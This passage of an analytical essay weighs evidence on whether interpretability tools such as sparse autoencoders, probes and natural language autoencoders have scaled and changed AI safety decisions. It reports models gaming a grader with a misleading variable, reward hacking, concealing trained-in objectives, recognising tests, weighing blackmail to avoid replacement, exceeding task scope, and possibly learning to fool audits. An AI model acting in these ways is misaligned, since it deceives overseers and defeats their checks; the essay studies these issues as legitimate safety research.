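Better designs might fix this, but researchers need reliable tests to identify them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of them delete features and record the effect on a classifier. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, so they would rank a half-trained autoencoder above a finished one. Other measures were noisy. On single-feature probing, one run of each of two autoencoders can distinguish them only if their scores differ by at least about 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of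 about that size, 0.03, on such a test, although they averaged three runs, which reduces the noise.

Chanin also compared four variants of one design. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished them with any confidence, and four of those seven measure reconstruction, which had proved a poor guide on the artificial data. The most reliable measure of feature quality was a probing test with 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

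### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Another way to judge a method is to compare it with the simplest tool that does the same practical job. Smith and colleagues published such a comparison in March 2025. The job was to detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B, including messages with jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

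They trained their detectors on about 4,000 messages and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test messages were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected sparse autoencoders to help with new messages, because a detector that used only a few readable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training messages.

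The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations. On the new messages it had an AUC of 0.999, meaning it ranked a harmful message above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training messages well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new messages. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

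The autoencoder caused part of the gap by discarding relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations had an AUC on the new messages 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. The team couldn't tell whether the rest of the gap came from bad features or from the model having no simple concept of harmful intent.

The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating the two classes was a question-mark feature, which led them to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned to rely on them.

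Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority because of the probing result and other groups' failures at steering and at removing dangerous knowledge. They thought the field had probably over-invested in the method, though they didn't call it useless. They had released Gemma Scope less than a year earlier, so their judgement carries more weight than an outsider's would.

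#### The same question on 113 datasets

A single task could be unrepresentative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to identifying which athletes play basketball. They also made the tasks harder with very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data.

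Most of these tests measured whether a researcher would gain by adding autoencoder probes to the usual options. For each dataset, an automatic procedure chose the method that did best on validation data, and the team then scored that method on separate test data to avoid picking a winner in hindsight. With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it chose one more often, on up to 40 datasets, but there was no meaningful gain on average.

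The two studies aren't fully independent, since Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. One commenter on *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the second study, thought using the same layer for every task was unfair, because a concept might have a clean feature at another layer. That could explain some of the losses, but a linear probe worked at the chosen layer without a search through other layers.

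### Discovery instead of detection

Both studies tested concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance and had labelled examples for. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders should instead be used for what they do well, which is finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's decisions, and that poor results on known concepts are no reason to abandon that use. A linear probe can't find such concepts, because someone first has to decide what it should detect.

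Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the DeepMind post, objected to the test itself. He argued that even an autoencoder that decomposed a model's activations perfectly might not produce better detectors, because nothing guarantees that a classifier based on a few concepts will work better on new data. He would rather test whether a person can improve a classifier by reading its features and removing the irrelevant ones. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, removing its reliance on gender without any examples labelled by gender.

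Another reply was that the model's own concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though it would be more faithful to the model.

These replies are good, but simple tools have also done well at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same accidental patterns in their datasets without autoencoders. Deleting gendered words worked well on the biographies, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. He adds that ordinary semantic search of the training data was a good baseline in an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden flaw.

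Later results are mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 system that uses autoencoder features to remove information about language from text representations, so that a search can match documents across languages. This is a practical use, but it doesn't explain what a frontier model is doing. They also report a benchmark for controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B replies. Steering with a plain difference between average activations scored 84.5, while steering with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain some of the gap.

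### What steering Claude 3 Sonnet established

Both conditions can be applied to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. On faithfulness, the result shows that the model's middle layer has a direction that later layers can turn into talk about the bridge. A random direction would be very unlikely to have that effect.

Holding the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value doesn't establish how Sonnet normally uses it, because so large a change could act through a route that is normally inactive, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. The team's test with the question about Kobe Bryant is better evidence of normal use, because they switched off features that the prompt had activated naturally. Neither test shows that the bridge feature represents only the bridge, or that the model stores what it knows about the bridge only there.

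The result is weak evidence of usefulness. A researcher could get a bridge direction with less work by collecting some texts that mention the bridge and some that don't, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. This takes a few hundred texts and no dictionary, and it is the same kind of method that scored twice as high as autoencoder features on the language benchmark. Anthropic could easily test whether it would have worked as well on Sonnet. The dictionary's advantage would be with concepts that, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge, nobody would have thought to collect texts for.

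## Changing a decision about safety

The decision reading requires a finding from a model's internals to change a decision about safety. A finding does this if the developer or a regulator would have released, trained or safeguarded the model differently without it. An explanation can be faithful and outperform every simpler tool without having this effect.

This definition is hard for outsiders to check because it depends on what the company would have decided without the interpretability finding. A company might announce that it delayed a release because its interpretability team found that the model hides errors. If testers had already caught the model doing so, the interpretability finding didn't change the decision. An unpublished finding could also have been decisive.

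### A ladder of influence

Outsiders rarely know what a developer would have done without the interpretability results, so it helps to sort cases by how strong the visible link is between those results and the decision.

| Rung | What has to happen | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The developer describes internal findings in a system card | Whether anyone used them |
| Used as evidence | Assessors rely on the findings to judge the model | Whether they would have judged it differently otherwise |
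| Led to a fix | The developer changes the training or a safeguard because of a finding | Whether ordinary testing would have prompted the same fix |
| Decided a release | The developer releases or withholds a model because of a finding | Whether the model's behaviour was reason enough |
| Required by a rule | A law or binding policy makes release depend on internal evidence | Whether the evidence ever stops a release |

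A rule is the strongest commitment on the ladder, but it doesn't necessarily have the largest effect. If a law required an internal audit and every model passed, the law would lead to many audits without changing any releases.

### Natural language autoencoders

Much of the detailed evidence about pre-release audits concerns one method at one company. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented Anthropic's way of turning an activation into a paragraph of English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives one activation vector in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor,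 gets only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimises the average of

‖**h** − **ĥ**(z)‖²

where **h** is the original vector, z is the description, and **ĥ**(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from it. A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry much of the information in the vector.

The formula doesn't require the description to be readable, so training could in principle produce a code that only the two parts can use. To discourage this, the team first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good outputs, to train the verbalizer to write descriptions that the reconstructor could use, and the figure rose to 60–80%. In some early runs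 that skipped the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The final versions seem free of hidden codes, because the reconstruction got only slightly worse when the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

The descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more trustworthy than claims that appeared once. But the team could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text. Safety researchers mostly care about other claims, such as that the model suspects a trick, and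 they have nothing comparable to check those against.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One investigation concerned early versions that sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In the Russian case, the NLA descriptions called the user a Russian speaker before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue, appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

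The team therefore suspected a fault in the training data, perhaps that some examples paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for a wider audience, also credits the method with helping to find them.

This case comes closest to "led to a fix". A developer that had found these examples would have little reason to keep them, though finding faulty data isn't the same as repairing it. It is less clear that the NLA was needed, because anyone reading the replies could see the problem, and a search for training examples whose prompt and answer were in different languages would probably have found the cause. The NLA's most likely effect is that Anthropic understood the fault sooner.

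The second investigation affected how the auditors interpreted a suspicious behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. This might have been deception, since its instructions were to report results accurately. According to the NLA descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

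Attribution graphs supported part of this account by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" was active on the original problem and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. This is good evidence that Opus relied on its own earlier answer, but it isn't evidence about deception. The reassuring conclusion about deception rests on where a few words appear in descriptions that are often wrong about details. The case belongs on the "used as evidence" rung, and it shows that internal evidence can reduce assessors' worry as well as increase it.

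### Tests that the model recognises

Internal evidence can also affect a decision by changing how much weight assessors give to ordinary tests. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested, the good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reported internal tests of it. NLAs offered a way to look for it when the model writes nothing about being tested.

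Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, seven about alignment and nine about capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each token, and had a language model check whether the descriptions referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the whole response as aware. More than 5% of responses were counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it might be in a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of responses on only one evaluation, a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the NLA measure reached 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

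The 5% line comes from a comparison with real use. The researchers ran the same procedure on 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions and it marked two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored only slightly above 5% might not differ from ordinary use at all. The rule that one description is enough also magnifies small errors. If the checker wrongly flagged just one description in 1,000, the share of responses it marked would be

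1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. But the same rule applied to the coding sessions, so it can't easily explain a result as high as 26%.

The measure also changed as expected when the researchers manipulated the model's likely beliefs. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although some of the differences were within the noise. In the blackmail scenario, however, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, because the 50 tokens mostly missed the sentence in which the model stated its suspicion, and the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it either. The researchers recommend the measure only for comparing one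 evaluation with another.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, three months before the study came out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the pre-release audit found cases of unspoken awareness, so those cases count as evidence in an assessment. They also plan to include NLA checks for awareness in future audits. This suggests that the systematic comparison over 16 evaluations came too late to affect the release.

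#### Claude Mythos Preview

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, produced a related finding about training. In one task, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and put a variable named "No_macro_used", set to True, at the top of its script. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader that the variable might mislead, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Anthropic included the finding in the model's system card.

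Anyone who read the script could have seen that the variable was false. The internal evidence added a probable motive, which matters because a careless mistake and an attempt to fool the grader need different fixes. The team tested a similar inference on Opus 4.6. They told it in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for a random odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered Opus with the difference between the two vectors. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. So the descriptions had identified something that influenced the choice, at least in this artificial setting and in a different model from Mythos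 Preview.

### An audit with a known answer

Auditors of a real model don't know whether they missed something, so the auditing game of 2025 planted something for them to find. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and others would do damage, such as giving low scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

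To win, an auditor must find the root cause of the model's odd habits, not just list them. The root cause is that the model exploits what it has learned about flaws in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different sets of tools. The agent could find the root cause without the training data when it had an NLA and could talk to the model. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read NLA descriptions that labelled the habit as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general text didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

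How impressive this is depends on how well the agent could do by searching the training data instead. When it could search the early training data, which contained the made-up documents, a query like "reward model" often found them almost at once, and the NLA didn't help. Developers have their own training data, so they can always search it. But search did worse when the agent had the data from every stage of training, because it looked mainly in the later stages. In that setting, the NLA improved its results. The NLA seems to help most when an auditor doesn't know where to look.

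Already knowing the answer also helped the team get results from the NLA. The team trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where previous work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in the team's other evaluations, their output mentioned individual biases but never the root cause. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no reason to choose the earlier layer.

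No release depended on the game, so it doesn't belong on the ladder. It is still useful for estimating how often an audit would catch a hidden objective. Anyone who bases a decision on an audit that finds nothing has to assume a value for that rate.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an audit catches 75% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, and the developer initially sees a 10% chance that its model has one. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective. The audit catches 75 of them and clears the other 925 models, including 25 that have one, so a clean result lowers the probability to 25 / 925, or about 2.7%.

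The fall from 10% to 2.7% changes the decision only if the developer's risk threshold lies between those two figures. A developer that releases only below 5% would have held the model back before the audit and can now release it. One that insists on less than 1% holds it back either way. One that accepts up to 20% would have released it without an audit and still does after a clean result. The developer has to set the threshold before the audit, because otherwise a company that wants to release can see 2.7% and decide that 3% was acceptable.

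The calculation so far treats the audit as a single package, so to find what interpretability contributes, we have to compare the full audit with behavioural tests alone. If those tests would catch 60% of hidden objectives, 40 of the 940 models that pass them would still be bad, or 4.3%. Adding internal methods lowers this to 2.7%. The internal evidence would therefore change the decision if the threshold for release were 3%. At 5%, the behavioural tests alone would already justify release.

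Evaluation awareness can have the opposite effect. Suppose assessors learn that the model recognises many of their tests and conclude that the tests would catch only 30% of hidden objectives. The same clean result then leaves 70 bad models among 970, or 7.2%. That is above the 5% threshold, so a finding about the model's internals could stop a release even though nobody has found anything wrong with the model. This is probably the most realistic way for results like those on Opus 4.6 to affect a decision.

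False alarms matter too, given how often NLA descriptions are wrong. If the full audit also flagged 10% of the 900 harmless models, it would raise 165 alarms, of which only 75 (45%) would be real. A clean result would be nearly as reassuring as before, with a 3.0% chance that the model is harmful. False alarms therefore mainly weaken the audit's positive findings, because a developer facing commercial pressure can reasonably say that an alarm is more likely to be false than true.

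#### Evidence that confirms a planned release

The counterfactual definition implies that a clean audit result had no influence if the release went ahead as planned. That seems too strict, because an audit that could have blocked a release is useful even when it doesn't. The developer with the 20% threshold, for example, would have released the model without an audit, but in 7.5% of cases the audit would have found a hidden objective and stopped the release.

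After a clean result, any company can claim that a bad one would have stopped it. A fair compromise is to count confirming evidence as influence if the developer committed in advance to a result that would have changed the plan. By this standard, a measure such as NLA awareness isn't yet ready to be used to decide a release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they call their rule of one description in 50 arbitrary. A company could set a limit on the score, but would have trouble defending it.

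### Probes in everyday safeguards

Developers already use one internal method, activation probes, outside audits. Probes form the first layer of the monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company's largest reinforcement learning runs and its coding agent's internal traffic skip that layer. A safeguard that depends on probes would have to work differently without them, so it satisfies the decision reading if probes count as interpretability.

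People in the field disagree about whether linear probes count as interpretability. Astral Codex Ten includes them in its list of interpretability techniques, but calls them the "dumbest possible" one. A probe doesn't qualify if interpretability has to explain a model's behaviour, because it detects a pattern without showing how the pattern arose or what the model does with it. Probes can still be useful tools, and they did better than sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests.

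Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating at a task. Goodfire says its probes can detect this in real time, but it sells such tools, so the performance claim needs an outside check. Even accurate probes would not show that models "know" they are cheating, as the title claims. If models usually cheat by editing the files that contain the tests, a probe could catch most of the cheating by responding to those edits, whether or not anything in the model represents them as cheating. The developer could use the probe for detection either way, but would have an explanation only if the model did represent the edits as cheating.

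One way to handle the disagreement is to imagine replacing the probe with a classifier that reads the model's text, is just as accurate, and uses as little compute. If the developer would be just as happy with the classifier, the developer is using the model's internals only to save compute. A probe for unspoken evaluation awareness would be different, since the text would contain no sign of it for a classifier to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think linear probes may also be able to detect such awareness. Probes therefore show that signals from inside a model can shape a safeguard, but not that understanding the model's computation has done so.

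### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would give Goodfire access to its training runs. Goodfire is one of four outside assessors, along with Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and METR (which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems). Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the aim as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

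OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire aims for interpretability findings that lead to fixes. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese technology news article from IT之家, reports Goodfire's announcement that "model forensics" should help OpenAI find problems that conventional monitoring may miss. The announcement is evidence only of an intention. A published example of such a problem, and of the change in training that followed, would be stronger evidence that interpretability had changed a decision about safety than the language-switching case, where the fault was visible in the model's replies.

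Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and asks what "deep access" means. Apollo Research's more specific terms support the complaint. Apollo will spend four months assessing four stated claims, including that training did not reward subversion, and will publish two reports, whereas Goodfire's terms specify an area of work but no claim that its findings could refute.

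Outsiders may also struggle to learn whether Goodfire's findings change OpenAI's plans, because they would have to know what those plans were before OpenAI saw the findings. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. A second assessment planned with Transluce for early 2027 comes closer to what is needed, because it is to include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. However, it will cover OpenAI's alignment evaluations, not Goodfire's work.

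OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, possibly for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The same article reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. IT之家 relays that Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several developers. The possible price shows that OpenAI expected interpretability to be useful, but not that any finding has changed how it trains or releases models.

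ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also links the four assessments to a formal commitment. The company says they support its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. This is still some way from "required by a rule", because the accord is voluntary and an assessor could examine safety controls thoroughly without looking at any activations.

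Using internal evidence to fix a model may also make that evidence unreliable. Dubach worries that if a developer rewarded models for activations that an NLA describes as harmless, the models would learn to produce such activations but might keep the dangerous tendency. A later audit with the same tool would then find no problem. A developer that uses interpretability to correct a model during training may therefore need a different internal method to judge the result.

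### When behaviour is reason enough

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. According to ITPro, the problem was that the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, which anyone could understand without interpretability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the decision as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

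The stated reason for the decision is the model's behaviour. Someone at OpenAI may also have looked at the model's internals, but the findings would have made little difference, because a model that exceeds its instructions in testing has failed the test, whatever mechanism is responsible. Goodfire's arrangement can't have contributed, because OpenAI announced it about seven weeks after news of the decision. The standard in OpenAI's post is also largely behavioural. It requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, and its monitors depend on what is visible in a model's reasoning and actions.

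Although bad behaviour is a sufficient reason to stop, later good behaviour is a weaker reason to start again. Suppose OpenAI retrains the model and it then stays within its tasks in every test. The training may have removed the cause of the problem, or it may have produced a model that recognises the tests and exceeds its instructions only elsewhere. Both possibilities predict the same test results, so more tests of the same kind would do little to show which had happened. Internal evidence could help if, for example, researchers knew the mechanism behind the original failures and could check whether it was still active. They would have to identify that mechanism while the model was still failing, and then decide before retraining what they would accept as proof that it had gone.

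## How skeptics and proponents argue from different meanings

If a developer decides what it will accept as proof before retraining a model, nobody can later say that it changed the standard. The public argument about interpretability has mostly lacked such a standard. People use "scale" in different senses, sometimes within one article, and many of their conclusions do not conflict.

### The two arguments

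Written out in full, the proponent's argument goes like this:

1. Skeptics said that interpretability methods would not scale to frontier models.
2. In 2024, researchers ran sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 and found features that people could recognise.
3. A method that does this has scaled.
4. Therefore the skeptics were wrong.

The skeptic's argument is shorter:

1. Interpretability scales only if it lets people understand frontier models.
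2. Researchers understand only a small part of what any frontier model computes.
3. Therefore interpretability has not scaled.

The proponent's third premise uses the size reading, and the skeptic's first premise uses the coverage reading. On these readings, both could be right, because a method can run on GPT-4 and explain very little of it. The proponent's argument fails if the skeptics in its first premise meant coverage. The skeptic's argument is sound under the coverage reading but doesn't answer someone who claimed only that the method ran.

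Templeton and colleagues recalled a worry that sparse autoencoders might not work on the largest models and would therefore "be unable to practically contribute to AI safety". That inference is reasonable, since a method can't make the largest models safer if it can't run on them. But it doesn't follow that a method that can run on them will make them safer.

The venture capital firm a16z went much further, writing in a policy memo that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, complained about the memo on 21 May 2024, the day the Claude 3 Sonnet study came out, so a16z almost certainly wasn't relying on that study. One reader replied that a16z was to blame for the error, because Anthropic's interpretability team had always said much remained to be done. Casper agreed that the team had been clear about this, but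 thought its headline claims had contributed to the misunderstanding.

### Where the main participants stand

In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) judged the Claude 3 Sonnet study by whether it was useful. On 5 May he had published ten predictions, each with a probability, about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. He concluded that the paper had done the first three, which included showing features that look coherent to a human reader, but none of the other seven. One of those seven was finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as competing methods could.

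Casper had given a probability p to each of ten things the paper might do. He scored it by adding 1 − p for each thing it did and subtracting p for each thing it didn't, which came to −0.74. The paper did three of the ten, so he must have expected 3.74, less than one more than it achieved. Casper called that underperformance, but his more serious complaint was that Anthropic kept leaving out comparisons with simpler tools.

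He also accused Anthropic of making "motte and bailey" claims, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. One of his examples was the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." This is true if it means that some features of a large model are interpretable, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the features explain the model.

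Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, told *The New York Times* in an article published the same day that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". He presumably meant the doubt about whether the method would work on a large model. He added that many other challenges lay ahead, and in July he described some of them in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah and Casper appear to disagree about the paper, but their statements can both be true.

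In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is closest to the decision reading, because developers detect problems in order to act on them. Amodei acknowledged that coverage was low. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and Anthropic had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. That would be at most about 3%, or closer to 1% if we count only the 12 million or so live features.

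Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied three weeks later in AI Frontiers. They used all three readings, each of which needs its own evidence. On size, they wrote that interpretability work "might not scale reliably to state-of-the-art AIs". On coverage, they wrote that a terabyte-sized model probably has no explanation short enough to grasp. On usefulness, they wrote that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". They also wrote that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, although its researchers had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in particular.

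Their argument about length works well against a short explanation of a whole model. If a paragraph could capture everything a model does, they point out, developers could build a far smaller model that does the same. But this doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour. A paragraph can explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, without giving developers enough information to build a smaller version of the model.

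Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind began as a proponent and has become skeptical about coverage. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda considers his most ambitious early vision of the field "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. In an essay that year about deceptive AI, Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests would give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, but that interpretability was still worth having as one layer of defence.

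*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda published in late 2025, announced that his team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead work on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that track some longer-term safety goal. It describes the size question as one of several "basic hurdles" that researchers have cleared.

In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, interpretability researcher Atticus Geiger instead divides the field into three tasks: predicting what a model represents or will do, controlling it, and understanding it. For prediction, he would use an ordinary probe. For control, he thinks researchers too rarely compare their methods with fine-tuning (further training on examples) or with simply asking the model for the behavior they want, such as talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. He says understanding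 is the core of mechanistic interpretability and requires showing that the network carries out a particular algorithm. His division adds a second ambiguity to the debate, since a method might scale for prediction but fail for understanding.

| Who | When | What would count as success | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah | May 2024 | The method works on a large model, with more hurdles to come | Size |
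| Casper | May 2024 | The method matches or beats other tools at finding and fixing flaws | Decision |
| Amodei | April 2025 | Internal checks reliably detect most problems | Decision |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | May 2025 | People can grasp the model's reasoning, and safety benefits | All three |
| Nanda | Late 2025 | The method succeeds on measurable tasks tied to a safety goal | Decision |
| Geiger | Undated talk | A separate test for predicting, controlling and understanding | Depends on the task |

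Skeptics and proponents also work together. Casper and Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long list of the field's unsolved problems, with Anthropic's Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey.

### The charge of moving goalposts

Skeptics and proponents accuse each other of changing their standards. The accusation is fair if the same person or group raises a standard after an opponent has met it, or lowers one after failing to meet it, and then judges the original claim by the new standard. If one skeptic doubted in 2023 that the method would run on large models, and a different skeptic demands full coverage in 2025, neither has changed their standard.

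Doubts about size alone did exist before May 2024. Templeton and colleagues wrote that earlier work had left open whether an engineering obstacle, or a deeper difference in how large models operate, would stop the method from working on them. A commenter on Casper's post said people could have argued beforehand that larger models would be harder, because the method needed more optimisation, or easier, because fewer concepts would have to share neurons. Anyone who held the simple form of this doubt should acknowledge that the 2024 studies answered it.

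Casper didn't hold it in that form. Filan (2023) interviewed him in May 2023, a year before the Sonnet study, about how to tell whether interpretability was making meaningful progress, and about a benchmark he had helped develop to test whether interpretability tools can find Trojan horses, hidden flaws that someone has planted in a network. Casper's blog posts from that period complained that the methods failed to scale, but he objected mainly to how much work they required from human experts. His ten predictions were also public before the paper was. So the charge that he moved the goalposts fails.

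Hendrycks and Hiscott ignored a result that bears directly on their doubt about size, though they didn't change their standard here. They still raised the doubt a year after the studies of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and the only large language model they named as evidence was Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind's researchers had studied in 2023. The word "reliably" makes their doubt somewhat easier to defend, since the features in GPT-4 were much less convincing than those in Sonnet.

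Proponents once had a more ambitious goal. In an early talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda described the aim as reverse-engineering the algorithms that models learn and making them understandable, with scientific rigour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from April 2024, says the field "aims to completely specify a neural network's computation". Amodei remembers Olah as unusual for seriously trying to understand everything neural networks do.

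Google DeepMind's team has since openly narrowed its original goal, giving disappointing progress as one reason, and doesn't claim to have achieved it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) conceded the skeptics' point about coverage more bluntly than most skeptics make it. He said, in cruder words, that the whole effort towards near-complete understanding had been useless for the problem he was describing.

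A subtler version of the charge could still apply to proponents. The DeepMind team says its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that some of the best work by interpretability researchers involves little understanding. If people later count that work as "interpretability", the field will get credit for something it never set out to do, and readers may assume it made progress on its original aim.

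### Disagreements that remain

Some disagreements disappear once everyone has said what they mean by "scale". The ones that remain are more interesting because evidence could change people's minds about them.

#### Whether partial understanding is enough

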